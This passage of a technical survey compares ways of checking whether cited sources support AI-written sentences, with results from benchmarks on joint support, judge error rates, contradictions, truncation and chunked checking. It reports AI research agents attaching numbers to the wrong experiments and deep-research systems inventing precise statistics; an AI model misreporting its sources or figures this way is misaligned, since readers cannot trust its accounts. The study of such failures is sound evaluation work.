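The value of m depends on the task. Schreieder and colleagues note that in citation text generation, where a model writes a passage about a paper, the model typically receives only that paper. With only one source, joint support can't arise. It can arise more often in question answering and summarisation, which mostly rely on several citations per claim.

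A sentence with a single citation can't have joint support, so citation counts put an upper bound on how often joint support could be needed. The counts given earlier for audio and video citations imply that at most 26% of Gemini-2.5-Flash's outputs, and 4% of Qwen3-Omni-Instruct's, could have needed joint support as cited.

Such bounds may be too low for a perfect system, because models often leave out sources their answers need. Buchmann and Gurevych measured this by giving models about 20 documents per question, knowing in advance which ones were necessary. For the questions a model answered correctly, they calculated the share of necessary documents it cited. RepliQA and BoolQ-M need one document per question, while MuSiQue and most of the NeoQA questions need several.

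| Model | RepliQA (%) | BoolQ-M (%) | MuSiQue (%) | NeoQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 87.0 | 93.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.6 | 100 | 74.2 | 91.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.8 | 99.9 | 76.1 | 81.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6 | 99.3 | 54.3 | 61.6 |

On the multi-document questions, most models gave too few citations. They cited the document containing the answer more reliably than documents from earlier steps of the reasoning. In the coup example, such a model would cite the report of the coup but not the page that identifies the capital. A pooled check should then reject the answer too, unless it accepts the missing fact as common knowledge.

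Benchmarks designed to test synthesis have many multi-source cases. In CAQA, 48% of the items involve several citations. *AuthTrace* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) labels 2,099 questions about the writings of five Chinese authors with the number of documents needed to answer each; 26% need two documents and 12% need three or more. These shares do not estimate m for ordinary answers, because the benchmark designers chose how many such items to generate.

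Another researcher could measure m, the share of supported sentences with no fully supporting citation, directly from the human labels that Liu and colleagues collected for the search engines of early 2023. Their published precision score doesn't give this share, but the labels are public.

### The CiteVerifier experiment

In *CiteVerifier*, Wojtasik, Dolega and Piasecki (2025) tested several judges on both separate and pooled (in their term, "merged") checks. They used questions from HotpotQA, a dataset that requires reasoning over more than one document. Command R+, a language model specialised for answering from retrieved documents, wrote the answers and citations.

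The researchers randomly sampled 1,000 answers, used TRUE to filter them down to 399, and manually verified 100 correct ones. They then wrote a plausible but false version of each. Every answer came with ten documents, two of them relevant, and every sentence had one or two correct citations.

One answer says that Liuzhou had a larger population than Liaoyang in 2010 and gives both figures, each from a different document. The false version swaps the cities and changes the figures. The merged scheme had five settings:

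| Setting | Documents in the premise | Sentence | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | The relevant documents | True version | Supported |
| Added document | The relevant documents plus one or two others | True version | Supported |
| Incorrect answer | The relevant documents | False version | Unsupported |
| Replaced document | One relevant document and one on a similar topic | True version | Unsupported |
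| Removed document | One relevant document | True version | Unsupported |

In the separate scheme, the judge saw one document at a time in three settings: a true sentence with a correct citation, a false sentence with the same document, and a true sentence with an irrelevant document. Wojtasik and colleagues counted "supported" as the right verdict for every correct citation, even if the document covered only part of the sentence, which is a looser standard than the strict per-citation check.

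The table shows the percentage of English cases each judge accepted. High numbers are good in the "supported" and "correct citations" columns, while the other two columns show false acceptances. Command R+ appears twice because the researchers reported two prompts for the separate scheme. A dash means the study lists no English result.

| Judge | Merged: supported | Merged: unsupported | Separate: correct citations | Separate: wrong pairs |
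|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUE | 92.3 | 19.7 | 39.0 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.7 | 13.4 | 49.1 | 1.8 |
| Command R+, lenient separate prompt | 92.3 | 25.8 | 96.3 | 19.2 |
| Command R+, stricter separate prompt | 92.3 | 25.8 | 67.9 | 4.4 |
| Bielik 2 11B | 94.7 | 24.7 | 66.5 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 97.2 | 45.5 | 88.1 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4o | 90.7 | 14.7 | – | – |
| mDeBERTa | 63.4 | 24.7 | – | – |
| CiteVerifier | – | – | 80.3 | 13.9 |

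TRUE accepted 92.3% of supported cases in the merged scheme but only 39.0% of correct citations in the separate one. Most of the sentences needed both documents, so a judge that applies entailment strictly should reject many of these citations. The 39.0% is therefore a poor measure of TRUE's accuracy. Strict separate checking would discard 61% of the correct citations here, although some of those rejections may be TRUE's mistakes on documents that were sufficient alone.

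The 92.3% is probably too favourable, because the researchers had already used TRUE to select the answers. Llama 3.1 70B was not used to select them, and it still fell from 83.7% to 49.1%. However, those two results come from different prompts, and changing the prompt had a large effect on Command R+. In the separate scheme, Command R+ accepted 96.3% of correct citations and 19.2% of wrong pairs with one prompt, but 67.9% and 4.4% with the other. Overall accuracy was almost the same (85.9% and 86.6%), so the prompts mainly changed how much support the model required before accepting a citation.

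False acceptances were more common in the merged scheme for every judge with results in both schemes. TRUE, for instance, accepted 19.7% of unsupported cases in the merged scheme and 2.4% in the separate one. Part of the gap may come from the choice of cases. Many merged cases were true sentences missing half their evidence, which are harder to reject than sentences paired with an irrelevant document. Wojtasik and colleagues combine the five merged settings into one result per judge, so each setting's contribution is unknown.

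The sample is also small. The published percentages are consistent with 246 supported and 299 unsupported merged cases. If those counts are right, TRUE accepted only four more supported cases than GPT-4o did.

The researchers also trained a 355-million-parameter judge, CiteVerifier. Its training data included 10,000 sentences paired with a correct citation and 20,000 pairs with an irrelevant document or an altered sentence. This trains the model to recognise a useful source, which is a looser relation than entailment. CiteVerifier accepted 80.3% of correct citations. In a Polish translation of the test set, GPT-4o accepted 77.6% of supported merged cases and 56.4% of correct separate citations. TRUE, which was trained for English, fell to 61.0% and 27.1%.

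In another task, models had to pick the correct citations for a sentence from its ten documents. GPT-4o found 41.7% of them when it saw one document at a time and 89.0% when it saw all ten in a list. It rarely chose wrong documents in either format (0.5% and 1.6%). Command R+ did worse with the list, choosing exactly the right set for 27.8% of sentences, compared with up to 68.3% when it saw the documents separately.

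All these judges date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The experiment also did not test sentences with more than two correct citations. However, a strict per-citation check by definition wrongly rejects jointly supported sentences, and a better judge would apply that definition more consistently.

### Joint support is also hard for pooled judges

A pooled check can still reject a jointly supported sentence if the judge fails to combine the sources. Hu and colleagues tested whether judges could tell if the citations together supported an answer, partly supported it, contradicted it or were irrelevant. Besides unions, CAQA has "intersections", in which facts from several sources all concern one entity, and "concatenations", chains of facts like the Najibullah example. The table gives F1 scores.

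| Judge | One source | Union | Intersection | Concatenation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples in the prompt | 0.685 | 0.616 | 0.514 | 0.451 |
| GPT-4o, no examples in the prompt | 0.676 | 0.588 | 0.470 | 0.591 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on CAQA | 0.953 | 0.945 | 0.939 | 0.850 |

Training removed most of the gap, except on chains of facts. These scores cover all four labels, so they reflect false acceptances as well as false rejections. Some of CAQA's labels are also doubtful. Its example of an intersection is the claim that Steve Jobs was the computer designer for the Macintosh 128K and the NeXT computer, but the first source lists Jerry Manock as the Macintosh's designer.

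*ExpertQA* (2023) found more direct signs of false rejection. Its automatic judge, an NLI model, had high precision but low recall against human judgements, so it seldom accepted an unsupported claim but often rejected a supported one. The researchers report that it commonly made errors on claims that combine several pieces of evidence. One likely reason is that they scored each evidence sentence separately and used only the two with the highest entailment scores. A linking fact such as "Dr Osei led the Harlow trial" entails little of the claim by itself, so this selection could easily exclude it.

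### The case for separate checks

Separate checks match the way many people verify a claim. If one source supports the whole sentence, a reader needs to open only that source. With joint support, the reader has to open several, remember what each one says and work out the inference. Schreieder and colleagues suggest that single citations may reduce this effort. For medical advice or other high-stakes text, an editor could reasonably ask writers to state each fact with its own source before drawing a comparison. A strict separate check would enforce a source for each fact, but it would still reject the comparison.

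Separate verdicts can also identify the faulty source. Suppose the sentence "Harlow enrolled 412 patients and Denby 280 [1][2]" links to the wrong page for source 2. A pooled check gives 0 without showing which link is wrong. A separate check that recognises partial support would mark source 1 as partly supporting and source 2 as unrelated, so an editor would know which link to replace. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* asks annotators about individual citations for a similar reason, to find those that don't help support the sentence.

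This benefit depends on the labels. A strict yes/no check gives both sources 0 in this example, and it would do the same if both links were correct. Partial-support labels fix this for conjunctions but are less reliable for comparisons, where raters may disagree about whether to apply them. Wojtasik and colleagues favour separate checks for finding partial support but warn that such checks can't guarantee completeness, because every citation can pass while part of the sentence has no source.

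## Which unsupported claims does each check let through?

An unsupported sentence can get a passing score because the judge gets a verdict wrong, or because the scoring rule allows it even when every verdict is correct. Using a better model as the judge fixes only the wrong verdicts.

In a pooled check, the judge applies the same test as the AIS standard, so a perfect judge never accepts an unsupported sentence. The check can still miss faulty citations on a supported sentence. Per-citation checks can accept unsupported sentences even with a perfect judge, depending on how they combine the verdicts.

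Each row below is a separate invented case.

| Fault | Source 1 | Source 2 | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Harlow enrolled 412 patients | Denby enrolled 280 patients | Harlow enrolled 412 patients [1][2] |
| Swapped links | Harlow enrolled 412 patients | Denby enrolled 280 patients | Harlow enrolled 412 patients [2] and Denby 280 [1] |
| Swapped figures | Harlow enrolled 412 patients | Denby enrolled 280 patients | Harlow enrolled 280 patients and Denby 412 [1][2] |
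| Contradiction | Harlow enrolled 412 patients | Harlow enrolled 365 patients | Harlow enrolled 412 patients [1][2] |
| Invented cause | Harlow relaxed its entry criteria in March | Harlow's monthly enrolment doubled in April | Harlow's enrolment doubled because it relaxed its entry criteria [1][2] |
| Mismatched measures | Harlow enrolled 412 patients | Corran screened 190 people | Harlow and Corran enrolled 602 patients in total [1][2] |
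| Overgeneralisation | Harlow found fewer relapses on the drug | Denby found fewer relapses on the drug | Trials consistently find fewer relapses on the drug [1][2] |

### Padding and swapped links

In the padding case, source 1 supports the whole sentence, so the pooled sources do too. The writer could add twenty links to unrelated pages and a perfect judge would still give the sentence a pooled score of 1. ALCE's precision score penalises these extra links, but a system that reports only the pooled score does not reveal them.

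Swapped links are harder to detect. Both figures are right, but each link leads to a page without the figure it is attached to. A pooled check ignores where the markers are, so it accepts the sentence, which gets perfect recall. ALCE's precision score doesn't catch the error either, because it gives both citations 1, as it does for any two complementary sources.

A checker can catch the swap by testing only the words before each citation marker. "Harlow enrolled 412 patients" fails against source 2, and "Denby 280" fails against source 1. This works only if the writer puts each marker beside its claim. When all the markers come at the end, the sentence doesn't assign a figure to either source, so there is no swap to detect.

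A sentence can also name the wrong source in words, as in "The Harlow report gives Denby's enrolment as 280." If the pool keeps each document's title, a perfect judge can trace the figure to the Denby report. Without titles, it can't confirm any statement about who reported what, and should reject even the correct ones. The fact-checking system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) tests such claims separately. If a claim contains a word such as "said" or "announced" and the judge has reached a firm verdict, a second model call checks whether the cited passages establish who said what, and when.

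### Sources that contradict each other

A reader who finds 412 in one source and 365 in another, with no reason to trust either more, can't conclude that 412 is most likely right. A perfect pooled judge should therefore reject the sentence.

If the cited sources contradict each other, classical logic would count the claim as supported, because contradictory premises entail everything. A formal checker can screen out such premises, as *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* does, but a citation checker working on web pages has to rely on its judge to detect the conflict.

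Even with a perfect judge, the "any" rule accepts the sentence because source 1 supports it and one supporting source is enough. The "mean" rule gives 0.5, the same score as when the other source is merely irrelevant. The yes/no test gives "no" for both contradicting and irrelevant sources, so neither score can show that a source refutes the sentence.

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, keep the two labels apart. Their method splits an answer into claims and labels each document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. If D⁺ is the set of supporting documents for a claim and D⁻ the set of contradicting ones, the claim is in conflict when neither set is empty. The severity of the conflict is

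|D⁻| / (|D⁺| + |D⁻|)

For the Harlow sentence, this is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. In their worked example, an answer has six claims, each with at least one supporting document, so the "any" rule would give it a perfect score even though four of the claims also have a contradicting document.

In a test of how often this happens, GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B answered 100 questions from web pages that were known to disagree. Between 50% and 56% of the claims were in conflict, depending on the model and prompt, and asking for balanced answers made little difference. The "any" rule would pass all of those claims. The share would be lower for ordinary questions, and some of the contradicting pages may have been wrong.

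Labelling documents separately seems to work well for finding conflicts. Gemini-3.5-Flash found 90% of the conflicts in a test set of 2,293 examples, and 98% of the conflicts it reported were real. A pooled judge can also report conflicts if its instructions include that option, as in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, where "conflicting evidence" is one of four verdicts. The program in that paper accepts a "supported" verdict if the judge found at least one supporting passage with a confidence of 0.6 or more and reports that the evidence covers the claim. One passage can meet both conditions even if another contradicts it, so the system detects the conflict only if the judge chooses the "conflicting evidence" verdict.

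Repetition may make a judge more likely to accept a claim. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) gave language models news reports containing false claims about invented people and asked whether the claims were true. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the 80 claims when given one report and 71% when given three copies of it. For phi4, the share rose from 21% to 90%. Both models ignored a note explaining that the copies shared one source, while Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims when given the note.

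These models were judging whether a claim was true, not whether the reports supported it. A single report that states a claim is enough to support it. The result matters more when pooled sources conflict, because a judge with the same tendency could accept an early figure that three sources reprint over a correction that appears in only one.

### Links between facts that no source supports

In the invented-cause example, each source supports one fact, but neither suggests that the new criteria caused the rise in enrolment. A perfect pooled judge rejects the sentence because one event following another is weak evidence of a cause. Strict per-citation rules also reject it.

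Partial-support scoring accepts the invented cause because a citation passes if its source supports any part of the sentence. Source 1 supports the change in criteria and source 2 supports the rise, so both citations pass and nothing checks the word "because". *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for systems that write research summaries, defines citation precision this way. It also reports a pooled "claim coverage" score, which requires support for every claim in the sentence. A user who reads only the precision score could miss the invented cause.

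*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends that literature reviews separate reported observations, causal interpretations, and the reviewing system's own conclusions. A writer who followed this advice would present the link between the criteria and the enrolment as a guess, without a citation.

Mismatched measures raise a similar problem. The sum 412 + 190 = 602 is correct, but Corran's 190 people were screened, and some may never have enrolled. A judge that checks the arithmetic but not the units would accept the total. The total could also count people twice if the studies share patients. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns against treating papers on the same group of patients as independent evidence, and adding their enrolments would repeat that mistake.

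In practice, judge models accept false relations between true facts. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, suspected that models check the most prominent part of a claim and accept the rest if that part is supported. Existing test sets can't reveal this because the prominent part of their false claims is usually wrong.

The researchers created new false claims from clinical trial reports, scientific tables and charts. For each true claim, they had a model list five facts found directly in the evidence, then relations that combined those facts, then conclusions that combined the relations. They corrupted one relation or conclusion and left the facts intact. After human checks, about 200 false claims remained for each type of evidence.

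The table gives error rates in percent, calculated from the published accuracies. "Ordinary" false claims come from the original test sets.

| Judge | Trial reports: ordinary false claims accepted | Trial reports: false relations accepted | Trial reports: true claims rejected | Charts: false relations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.3 | 26.6 |
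| o4-mini | 8.9 | 23.2 | 13.9 | 36.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 26.6 | 28.7 | 49.3 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 13.4 | 26.1 | 13.9 | 39.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.4 | 17.7 | 15.8 | 23.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.4 | 13.8 | 24.3 | 16.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 23.8 | 14.1 |

Every judge accepted more false relations than ordinary false claims. GPT-5.4 made the fewest such errors on trial reports, but it also rejected about a fifth of the true claims. The two Claude models had a similar pattern, which the researchers attribute to general caution rather than better reasoning.

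Another experiment suggests that the models had trouble combining the facts, since finding the facts for them didn't consistently help. Accuracy rose on all three types of evidence only when the researchers also supplied the relations between the facts. Telling Gemini 3.0 Flash to be stricter reduced its false acceptances but also made it reject more true claims.

The pieces of evidence in these tests came from a single report, table or chart. A citation checker would have to combine separate documents, which may use different terms and definitions, and its error rates could be higher. The merged tests by Wojtasik and colleagues did use separate documents, but many of their unsupported cases were missing one of the documents, so they don't test false links between facts on their own.

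Swapped figures are a simpler kind of false relation. Both numbers appear in the pool, so a judge that only checks whether they are there would accept the sentence. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied this error in research papers written by AI agents. They checked 256 numerical claims by hand against the files the agents had produced. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did occur in the files, but they belonged to a different experiment, measure or run.

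A test for whether the number appears anywhere in the files accepted 87–95% of these misattributed numbers. A program that compares the words around a number with the labels on each possible source certified 85 claims, and human annotators could trace 78 of them to the right source. A language model given the same evidence accepted more of the traceable claims, but also about three times as many misattributed ones. An agent's files can contain thousands of results, many with the same value, so the error may be less common in a pool of two or three web pages.

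Sometimes the judge's instructions cause the error. Under a prompt in *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025), a document supports a general claim if it contains a specific instance of it. By that definition, Harlow and Denby each support "Trials consistently find fewer relapses on the drug" on their own, so a judge that followed the prompt perfectly would accept the sentence under any of the schemes. The definition is reasonable for finding documents relevant to a claim, but it is too loose for deciding whether the claim has enough evidence.

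### The "all" rule and the effect of judge errors

The "all" rule rejects all seven sentences in the opening table. With a perfect judge, it accepts a sentence only if every source fully supports it on its own. The rule therefore accepts nothing unsupported, as long as adding text never cancels support.

Sources that support a sentence separately but undermine it together are an exception. For example, a writer might cite two pages for "Only one trial has tested the drug." One page names Harlow as the only trial, and the other names Denby. Each page supports the sentence, so the "all" rule accepts it. Someone who reads both pages learns of two trials and should reject the sentence. Such cases are probably rare.

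The per-citation rule also rejects every sentence that its sources support only when combined. It gives 0 to both the invented cause and the valid comparison "Harlow enrolled more patients than Denby", so an editor can't tell from the score which one to remove.

Errors by the judge affect the per-citation rules differently. Suppose that none of a sentence's n sources supports it and that the judge wrongly accepts each with probability f. If the errors are independent, then

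- the "any" rule accepts the sentence with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ
- the "all" rule accepts it with probability fⁿ

Extra citations therefore raise the risk under the "any" rule and lower it under the "all" rule.

*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* provides realistic values for f. The researchers tested five judges on 208 pairs of scientific claims and passages with human labels. The most lenient, AttrScore-3B, accepted 90% of supported claims and 46% of unsupported ones. The strictest, DeBERTa-NLI, accepted 25% and 3%. With three unsupporting sources, the formulas give these chances of a false acceptance:

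| Judge | One source | "Any" rule, three sources | "All" rule, three sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 46% | 84% | 10% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 3% | 9% | below 0.01% |

DeBERTa-NLI is a poor choice for the "all" rule despite its low error rate here. If three sources each support a sentence, the same calculation gives DeBERTa-NLI only a 1.6% chance of accepting all three. The judges' strictness also changed the results on real answers. On identical outputs from research agents, judges scored between about 3% and about 18% of citations as unsupported. Most of the increase came from strict judges rejecting good citations.

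Assuming independence is optimistic, because a judge model can make the same mistake on several sources about the same topic. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested fourteen model configurations on legal citations that he had altered. The models missed at most 7% of the errors when he replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, 7–26% when he used another case cited in the same court opinion, and 39–63% when he kept the right case but changed the page number.

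The models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could read the text of the wrong page but often accepted it because it covered the right topic. Claude Opus 4.6 missed the most wrong pages in court opinions but wrongly flagged only 4.1% of valid citations. GPT-4o missed the fewest but wrongly flagged 34.9%. Some altered citations may have been acceptable by chance, since legal analysts who reviewed a small sample agreed with the expected labels only 84–88% of the time.

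### A pool wider than the cited sources

Some checks test a sentence against a wider pool than its own citations, such as everything the writer retrieved or the sources cited in neighbouring sentences. This can show that a claim has a basis somewhere, but it hides missing citations. If "Harlow enrolled more patients than Denby" cites only source 1, a pool that also contains the missing source 2 will still support it.

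*Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* measured the effect with formal logic. The researchers used P-FOLIO, a collection of logic puzzles with human-written solutions in which each step cites the premises or earlier steps it relies on. A language model, o3-mini, translated the steps into logical formulas. A program called Z3 then checked whether each step's cited premises could all be true while the step was false. If they couldn't, the premises entailed the step.

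The program tested 1,305 steps in this way. It then compared the failures with the full set of original premises for the puzzle.

| Result | Steps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed by the cited premises | 1,075 | 82.4% |
| Entailed only by the full set of premises | 191 | 14.6% |
| Not entailed by the full set | 39 | 3.0% |

The claim in one step is that a German politician belonged to both the Prussian State Parliament and the Nazi Reichstag. The step cites a premise that lists Heinrich Schmidt's memberships but does not cite the premise that he was a German politician. The claim needs both premises, so it fails when checked against the citation but passes when checked against the full set of premises.

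If the researchers had tested the steps against only the full set of premises, 1,266 of the 1,305 steps would have passed. These include the 1,075 steps that passed the first test, because their support came from the same premises, either directly or through earlier valid steps. The failure rate would have fallen from 17.6% to 3.0%, and the researchers would have missed 191 faulty citations.

The remaining 39 failures weren't all unsupported claims. The researchers attributed 21 to errors in human reasoning, 11 to translation errors and 7 to errors in the dataset's own formulas. In one reasoning error, the premise was that a song did not meet all of several conditions, including being classical music and being from the 12th century. The writer concluded that it was neither. Translation errors can also affect the steps that passed. The researchers reviewed 50 of those and judged 46 of the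 translations faithful.

Deep research systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations, show the same problem on a larger scale. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines three open-source systems in which several agents pass notes to one another. Its method first tests each sentence against all the inputs received by the agent that wrote it. A sentence that fails counts as a hallucination. If it passes, the method tests it again using only the inputs whose citations it carries, and a failure at this stage counts as a citation error.

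| System | Final-report errors that were hallucinations | Remaining errors, mostly in citations |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | about 31% | about 69% |
| MS-Agent | about 11% | about 89% |
| TrajectoryKit | 95% | 5% |

A test against the agent's full inputs would have missed most of the errors in AI-Q and MS-Agent, but few in TrajectoryKit, which often invented precise statistics. These results come from only 20 research questions. The method's labels matched human labels on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences, so the exact share of errors missed in each system is uncertain.

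A wider pool can still be reasonable, because one citation in a long report often covers several sentences. *DeepScholar-Bench* therefore also accepts sources cited within a set number of sentences before or after the one it is testing. This avoids penalising a writer who doesn't repeat a link, but it can pass a sentence whose own link is wrong if a neighbouring sentence has the right one. Hirsch and colleagues run the test on both pools, which distinguishes the two problems.

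### Errors by scheme

The table shows each check's result with a perfect judge that requires full entailment, except under the partial-support rule. "Accepts" therefore means that a better model can't fix the error, while "rejects" means that the error gets through only if the judge makes a mistake. For padding, the sentence itself is supported, and the error is the extra citation. The sentence in the last row is "Harlow enrolled more patients than Denby", which cites only the Harlow source. The wider pool adds the missing Denby source in that row and nothing relevant in the others.

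| Error | "All" rule | "Any" rule | Partial-support rule | Pooled, cited sources | Pooled, wider set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Swapped links | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts, unless it tests each marker separately | Accepts | Accepts |
| Swapped figures | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Contradiction | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects, but accepts in classical logic | Rejects, but accepts in classical logic |
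| Invented cause | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Mismatched measures | Rejects | Rejects | Depends on what counts as a part | Rejects | Rejects |
| Overgeneralisation | Rejects | Rejects | Depends on what counts as a part | Rejects | Rejects |
| Missing citation | Rejects | Rejects | Depends on what counts as a part | Rejects | Accepts |

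## How do context length and irrelevant text limit pooled checks?

Judges can handle only so much text in a pool because they have a maximum input length and many were trained on short texts. ALCE avoids both problems by using 100-word passages and allowing at most three citations per sentence. Gao and colleagues chose short passages because people can verify them more easily and more of them fit into a model's input. They limited the number of citations because extra ones usually didn't help. They note that commercial systems such as Bing Chat cite entire web pages.

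Language models measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At a typical rate of four tokens to three English words, whole pages and papers make far larger pools:

| Pool | Words | Tokens | Size relative to ALCE's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three ALCE passages of 100 words | 300 | 400 | 1 |
| Three web pages of 8,000 words | 24,000 | 32,000 | 80 |
| Six papers of 10,000 words | 60,000 | 80,000 | 200 |

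### The lengths that entailment models learned from

The TRUE model that ALCE uses was trained on six datasets: SNLI, MNLI, SciTail, FEVER, PAWS and VitaminC. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) describes NLI datasets as mostly sentence-level. *TRUE* (2022), the paper the model is named after, lists source lengths for the test examples it took from three of the six datasets. The training examples are probably about as long as these test examples.

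| Dataset | Average source (words) | Longest source (words) |
|---|---|---|
| PAWS | 21 | 37 |
| VitaminC | 28 | 265 |
| FEVER | 59 | 286 |

Even ALCE's 300-word pool is longer than any of these sources.

The paper's own experiments used a different NLI model, which was trained on the ANLI dataset and accepted up to 2,048 tokens. The researchers grouped test examples by source length and found that their three best methods all did worse on sources longer than 200 words. They measured this with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen consistent text scores higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one. The NLI model still scored above 0.825 on the longest sources, those over 500 words.

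Summaries may be harder to judge than other text, which could explain part of the decline. The long sources came almost entirely from summarisation datasets, and the short ones from dialogue, paraphrase and fact verification.

Later checkers were trained on somewhat longer texts. *A synthetic data approach for domain generalization of NLI models* (2024) describes TrueTeacher, a training set of news articles paired with summaries by language models. The articles come from CNN and the Daily Mail. In the two *TRUE* test sets that use only this collection, sources average 318 and 359 words. *MiniCheck* (2024), a small fact-checking model, was trained on two sets of synthetic examples, whose documents average 189 and 164 words. Three long web pages contain more than a hundred times as much text as one of these documents.

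### Truncation makes the verdict depend on order

The simplest way to fit a pool into a model is to cut off any text beyond the model's context limit. If the limit is 2,048 tokens and the pool contains three web pages of about 10,700 tokens each, the model would receive the first fifth of the first page and nothing from the other two.

The verdict then depends on the order of the citations. "Harlow enrolled 412 patients [1][2]" passes if source 1 gives the figure near the top. If the writer reverses the citations, the Denby page fills the whole input and the same sentence fails. A sentence that needs both sources fails in either order. Truncation can also cause a false acceptance, for example when the second source is a notice correcting the figure to 265 and the model never receives it.

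A checker could instead cut every source to the same length, which would leave about 680 tokens (510 words) for each of the three pages. Which sources the model receives would no longer depend on their order, but every source would lose its later text. The shortened text would probably still include a figure from a paper's abstract, but it would not include one from the results section.

### Keeping the best chunk brings back separate checks

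Another approach divides the pool into chunks, tests the sentence against each one and keeps the highest score. For chunks d₁ to dₘ,

score = the largest of φ(d₁, s), …, φ(dₘ, s)

Checking a sentence against each chunk separately applies the "any" rule to smaller pieces of text. If no chunk contains text from two sources, every jointly supported sentence scores 0. The method can also reject a sentence that one source fully supports, for instance when a report names the trial in its introduction and gives the number of patients ten pages later.

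SummaC checks a summary by testing each of its sentences against every document sentence, keeping the best score for each summary sentence and averaging these scores. Laban and colleagues adopted this method because the NLI models in their pilot experiments failed on documents of 50 or more sentences. In their example, the three summary sentences had best scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, and the low score correctly indicated that the third sentence had no support. When the model was given the whole document and summary at once, it gave a 0.91 probability of entailment.

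The longer test in that comparison also joined the three summary sentences into one hypothesis, so two things changed. With a larger model, splitting had no clear advantage. In *TRUE*, the 11-billion-parameter NLI model took whole sources as input and had an average AUC of 81.5 (on a scale of 100), compared with 81.4 for SummaC, which splits them.

A second version of SummaC sorts all of a sentence's scores into a histogram instead of using only the best one, and a small trained layer turns the histogram into one number. This version reached 74.4% balanced accuracy on six summarisation datasets, about five points above earlier methods. However, the histogram records only how many document sentences had each score, so it can't distinguish two passages that support different halves of a claim from two that support the same half.

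AlignScore, a 2023 checker, uses longer chunks. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes it as splitting the source into chunks of about 350 tokens and keeping the best score for each sentence. A chunk this size can include several related facts, but three long web pages would still make about 93 chunks.

*MiniCheck* is better at combining facts within a document. In part of its training data, each atomic claim follows only from two sentences together, and a matching negative example omits one of them. The 770-million-parameter model matched GPT-4's accuracy on a collection of ten datasets at 1/400 of the cost. If a claim has several documents, however, MiniCheck keeps the best single-document score, on the assumption that one document is enough. The paper says that users could join the documents instead, but that none of the datasets studied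 required this. A benchmark with few claims that need more than one document would not reveal that MiniCheck wrongly rejects such claims.

As with whole sources under the "any" rule, each extra chunk raises the risk of a false acceptance. With 93 chunks and independent errors, a judge that wrongly accepts 1% of chunks has about a 61% chance of passing an unsupported sentence. With an error rate of 0.1%, the chance is still 9%. The actual risk depends on how many chunks are close enough to the topic to confuse the judge. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that keeping only the maximum score makes SummaC sensitive to outliers.

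Some small checkers still use this method. *Adapting AlignScore Mertic for Factual Consistency Evaluation of Text in Russian* (2025) presents a Russian version of AlignScore that keeps the 350-token chunks and the best-score rule but makes the chunks overlap.

### Retrieval can miss a premise unlike the sentence

A checker can also search each source for the passages most similar to the sentence, then pool only those. *Fast and Accurate Factual Inconsistency Detection Over Long Documents* (2023) mentions seNtLI, an early checker with a retrieval step, designed to find inconsistencies in long documents. Three 100-word passages from each of five sources would make a pool of only about 2,000 tokens. Unlike the best-chunk method, pooling these passages can preserve joint support, because the judge sees them together.

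Selecting passages by similarity search fails when a necessary premise doesn't resemble the sentence being checked. Suppose a writer cites a long Harlow report and a Denby report for "The trial that Dr Osei led enrolled more patients than Denby." The Harlow report names Dr Osei on its first page and gives the enrolment only in a table row that reads "Randomised: 412". The search would probably find the first page and some paragraphs on how the trial recruited patients, but it could easily miss the table row. Even a perfect judge would then reject a supported sentence. If the search found the row but missed a footnote saying that the 412 people were only screened, the judge might accept an unsupported sentence.

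Gao and colleagues saw a related problem when they added citations to answers that ChatGPT had written without sources. The answers were often correct but didn't resemble any of the retrieved passages, so matching citations were hard to find.

Their retrieval results also show how much a short selection can leave out. On ASQA, the top five passages contained 56.8% of the expected short answers, while the top 100 contained 78.4%. That search covered 21 million Wikipedia passages, so searching a few cited pages should be easier. The figures also measure only whether the search found an answer, not whether it found every premise.

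### Does irrelevant text make long-context judges less accurate?

Recent language models can read much larger pools without any of these workarounds. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, gave four open models documents of up to 63,000 words (about 84,000 tokens), slightly more text than the six papers in the opening table. The models were writing cited answers, not judging them, so the study shows that pools of this size now fit into a model's input, but not how accurately a judge would use them.

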